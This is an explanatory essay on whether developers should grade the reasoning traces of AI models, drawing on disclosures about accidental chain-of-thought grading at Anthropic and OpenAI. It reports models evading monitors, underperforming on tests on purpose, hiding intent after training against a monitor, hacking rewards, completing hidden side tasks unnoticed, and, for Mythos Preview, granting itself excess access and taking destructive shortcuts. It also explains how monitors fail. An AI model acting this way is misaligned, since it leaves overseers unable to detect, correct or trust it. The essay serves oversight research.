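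When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The caveat about instructions doesn't cover the whole decline in monitorability. According to the card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, scores on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations also fell, and the card reports results for conditions in which nobody pushed the model to hide anything.

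The cause of the decline is uncertain. OpenAI changed other things between the two models, so the decline doesn't show that outcome rewards were responsible. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes the next token. Forkast blames this design for less readable traces. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more worried that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

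### What a step label covers

Checking each written step is enough to judge whether a solution is sound, since a proof can be valid even if the model guessed the result first. But marking a step as correct doesn't show that the model used it, or that the model wrote down everything that influenced its answer. For example, a model that rejects a loan because of the applicant's nationality could list four sound financial reasons, and a judge could mark each one correct.

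Step labels should therefore influence a model's reasoning most when a problem is too hard to solve without writing out steps. On easier problems, they may mainly improve the explanation.

An agent's actions don't have this problem, because a judge who blocks a harmful action prevents the damage whatever reasoning led to it. The argument about tampering doesn't require faithful traces either, because it concerns whether later results can reward an earlier step. Faithfulness matters most for the claim that selecting understandable steps produces systems that people understand. The tests support that claim only for reasoning that a model has to write down, and Astra's results suggest that developers can't assume the written part will stay informative.

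## Whether to grade the reasoning of models trained on outcomes

Process-based supervision of a reasoning trace rewards steps that look right to a judge. But developers can rely on the trace to reveal problems only if the model gains nothing by making it look right. A developer who trains a model by checking its answers therefore has to decide whether anything that sets the reward should also have access to the reasoning.

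Suppose a coding agent cheats on 1% of its tasks, and its trace mentions the cheating in 80% of those cases. If a trace doesn't mention cheating, the chance that the agent cheated falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Now suppose that further training cuts the mentions to 10% of the cheating runs but doesn't reduce the cheating. A trace with no mention then lowers the chance only to about 0.9%, so it provides almost no evidence that the agent didn't cheat. Ignoring false alarms, the share of runs that a monitor flags drops from 0.8% to 0.1%, which a developer could easily mistake for better behaviour.

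In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises against training reasoning traces to "look nice", all else equal. But it acknowledges that process supervision may require training the trace, and that future research might favour process supervision even if it makes traces less useful to monitors.

### What the grader looks for

The risk depends on what the grader scores. A PRM that checks whether 25% of $40 is $10 doesn't assess the model's motives, so the main risks are the usual PRM ones of reward hacking and less self-correction. Grading for correctness can also penalize candour by accident. If a model writes "I can't prove this, so I'll assume it", a strict grader will mark the step down, while the same gap without the admission may pass. Training can then teach the model to leave out warnings that are useful to the reader.

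Grading a trace for signs of bad intent is riskier, because the reward then depends directly on the text that a monitor relies on. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), strong training against a monitor of the trace led a model to hide its intent while it continued to misbehave. OpenAI recommended against putting such strong pressure on the traces of frontier models. It thought light pressure could improve a model, but urged extreme caution even then, because developers would find it hard to tell when the model started hiding its intent.

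Developers have good reasons to grade the explanation that users see, which is separate from the reasoning trace. The explanation should be accurate and comply with the company's policies, and a raw trace may not meet those standards. OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarize or clean up the trace for users, so that developers don't need to train the trace itself for public view. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend publishing internal traces, because outside pressure might push companies to sanitize them. Withholding the trace protects it from that pressure, but outsiders can't compare the summary with the original.

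*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training can still produce traces that hide bad behaviour even when the grader sees only the answer, and the paper gives two causes. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And since the answer depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each cause, but hiding the trace from the grader without them removes only the most direct pressure on the trace.

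### Anthropic's 8%

Companies have also graded traces by mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error was limited to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

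If the reward code ignored the trace, the exposure did no harm. Commenters on a post about the error disagreed about whether the trace would affect the reward. One argued that such tasks reward only completion, so Claude's thoughts wouldn't matter. Another replied that a reward model would naturally penalize a stated plan to cheat, even if its job was to judge task completion. Anthropic's report partly supports the second commenter. It says that preference models, which score responses by how good they seem, received the traces in some cases, and that the error "would have applied some supervision" to those traces. It is unclear how much, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

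In one of several relevant tests, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance didn't suffer, so the model wasn't relying on a private code in the wording, at least in mathematics. It may still have left relevant reasoning out of the text.

Other tests measured whether the model could keep a secret. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. A second test, Minimal-LinuxBench, showed no clear change from Opus. In a third test, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password from an investigator who tried to extract it over a long conversation. Anthropic concluded that the new model might be better at controlling its trace, but that its ability to do so was still low.

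These tests leave a lot uncertain. The secret was in the prompt, which may have made it harder to keep than a goal the model had acquired in training. Anthropic also didn't fine-tune the model on these tasks to draw out its full ability, so it couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. Opus 4.6 is a poor baseline for measuring the error's effect because the same error affected its training.

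A comparison with later models is slightly more informative. One commenter, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, reports that the error affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. The reduction made no significant difference to secret-keeping on SHADE-Arena or to a set of monitorability tests. Opus 4.8 was also less able to control its traces than Anthropic's other recent models. This is weak evidence that the error did little damage, since the two models presumably differ in other ways.

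### How hard it was to catch

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worried less about the damage to these models than about how the error had lasted so long. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier exposures. A separate error had affected under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also been able to see Opus 4's reasoning traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that the first error in Opus 4.6 should have prompted Anthropic to rework its process.

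It suggests that somebody could have found the larger error by reading what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 are clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of samples. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

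Redwood guesses that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outsider and admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the company. A random sample of tasks taken before a training run starts may also not represent the final mix.

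Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects the accidents aren't the main reason, and guesses it is largely because Claude models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply and sometimes think in the answer. If so, ordinary grading of answers would also shape the trace. Anthropic's report describes a similar risk.

### OpenAI's scan of its past training

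The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this kind of pressure on its traces. OpenAI later disclosed accidents of its own. It had built a system to automatically detect when training graded a trace, and running it on past training showed that some automated graders had read the traces of the models they were scoring. This happened in under 3.8% of samples for the most affected models, according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it was 1.5% of attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

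OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that could see the trace with the scores of graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference.
- It tracked a monitorability score over the affected part of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
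- It ran experiments that put pressure on traces in various amounts. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties of the traces that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

Redwood saw a draft, suggested changes, and mostly agreed with the analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

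The remaining concern is that grading could suppress rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model mentioned a goal of gaining power and the grader lowered its score. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times too high). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its traces, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. Comparing the graders couldn't rule this out either. Redwood notes that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither saw the trace, which would hide a much smaller effect of seeing it.

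Fifteen attempts in a million can still be a lot of data, because frontier training runs are enormous. If this run involved ten trillion tokens, which Redwood suggests is possible, the affected attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that is enough, because the company keeps the scale of its training secret. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. OpenAI's experiments tested other properties of traces, such as how confident they sounded, and these may change at a different speed.

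Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or something similarly concerning. Even then, it expected the trace to reveal most attempts at a damaging action. The more serious harm would be losing evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place, and later models trained on this model's outputs might inherit the problem.

Redwood's reviewers found the post reasonable if they give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but not convincing if they assume that the company reports evidence selectively. OpenAI did add answers to their most important questions before publishing.

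### What developers say they do

OpenAI says it remains committed to not applying optimization pressure directly to traces. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it planned to report how well each frontier model can control its trace alongside how easy the trace is to monitor. By September 2026, its practice was to hide traces from automated graders. It was also relying more on traces. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was expanding its monitoring of them.

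In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. In the April report, Anthropic says more exactly that it doesn't train against monitors that read traces or the network's activations, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. One is the technical error. The other is that some of the examples the model learned to imitate, which were based on transcripts from earlier models, had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Such filters give no reward, but they affect which traces the model learns from.

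The report also notes that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that has stopped grading reasoning can therefore still train on text shaped by grading done years before.

Unlike developers who have tried to avoid grading the reasoning, DeepSeek deliberately graded R1's with both its language and safety rewards. The safety reward came closer to grading the reasoning for intent.

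### Leave the trace alone, or train on part of the evidence

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum want developers to leave reasoning traces largely ungraded and put effort into monitoring them, because models often state their plans openly and a person can't check thousands of lines of code for a planted bug. The Forum also wants standard tests of monitorability, and for developers to use the results when they choose training methods and architectures.

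The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a stricter position. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, he says that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on any technique for inspecting that method. If they train on an inspection technique, he argues, they lose the ability to inspect the model where they most need it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, argues for more flexibility. Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour whenever a judge scores an answer, and the essay credits this practice with making current models fairly well behaved. It quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts that nobody has established yet. John Wentworth, an alignment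 researcher, accepts the parallel but objects to training against detectors of bad outputs as well.

The essay accepts that training on a monitor partly rewards misbehaviour that the monitor can't see. It proposes using some monitors in training and keeping others for evaluation, and it cites a few results suggesting that training may be safe if the monitors are strong and varied enough. Anthropic describes a similar separation in its own work. It uses one set of data to fix a problem and a second to measure progress, and it uses its audits and deployment monitoring for neither purpose.

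The two groups of monitors are hard to keep independent. If both read the trace, training against one may teach the model to write traces that also pass the other. Anthropic warns that supervising traces could affect evaluations even when the training tasks and the tests are quite different. So the proposal is worth researching, but a developer who tries it on a frontier model might not notice if it failed.

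### Reward the visible steps

Another option is to apply step rewards to finished work and to actions, which people can judge without reading the private trace. Mowshowitz's rule forbids rewards for the method, but the Forum's advice does not rule out training that produces better outputs and actions. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic responded with a version of this approach, adding training tasks that penalized such actions. Some tasks began after the bad action and trained the model to admit it and avoid making things worse.

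These tasks gave no reward for completing the job, so a model had nothing to gain by taking the same shortcut less visibly. With such a reward, hiding the shortcut could have earned the most. The feedback is close to the original idea of process-based supervision because it depends on the model's conduct rather than the result.

Grading a model's actions can't replace monitoring its reasoning trace, because some actions look harmless until the trace reveals their purpose. A model trained to make its actions look good may also learn to make its trace look good, as can happen when answers are graded. But when a judge correctly penalizes a harmful action, training at least discourages the harm itself, whereas penalizing the trace may only discourage the model from mentioning it.

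### Approve steps in advance

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers could return to approving a model's actions in advance, as in Farquhar and colleagues' MONA or Byrnes's reading of process-based supervision, so that later results can't reward an earlier act of tampering. Farquhar and colleagues, however, would wait to do this until people can no longer catch most reward hacking.

Developers can require approval in advance without grading the model's private reasoning. A judge could assess each proposed step and the explanation submitted with it, while a separate monitor reads the private reasoning but has no influence on the reward. An agent proposing to delete old discount codes would have to justify the deletion to the judge, and the monitor could check whether the private reasoning gives the same reason. The monitor would still be needed because the model could gain by misleading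 the judge. The published tests of MONA don't show whether this arrangement would work for long tasks.

### Look for evidence elsewhere

Anthropic relies less on traces than OpenAI does. In its April report, it says it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and that reading the trace isn't a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It claims only that a model can't do long, sequential reasoning about something without that showing in the text. It also relies on monitored use inside the company, audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and checks on the training data. In one test on a set of realistic reward hacks, a key part of its training monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems.

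Researchers can also look inside the network. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, interpretability tools found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, though it hadn't written this down. A monitor that read only the trace would have missed it. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't think such tools can replace traces yet, and until they can, it prefers architectures that force a model to write out long reasoning.

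Redwood agrees that Anthropic's safety case didn't rest much on reasoning traces, and takes this as a reason not to judge the company's wider safety work by these accidents. But training can also make other kinds of evidence less reliable. Redwood warns that if developers train on scenarios built to tempt a model, the model may learn to recognize tests. Training against interpretability tools would make those tools less trustworthy too.
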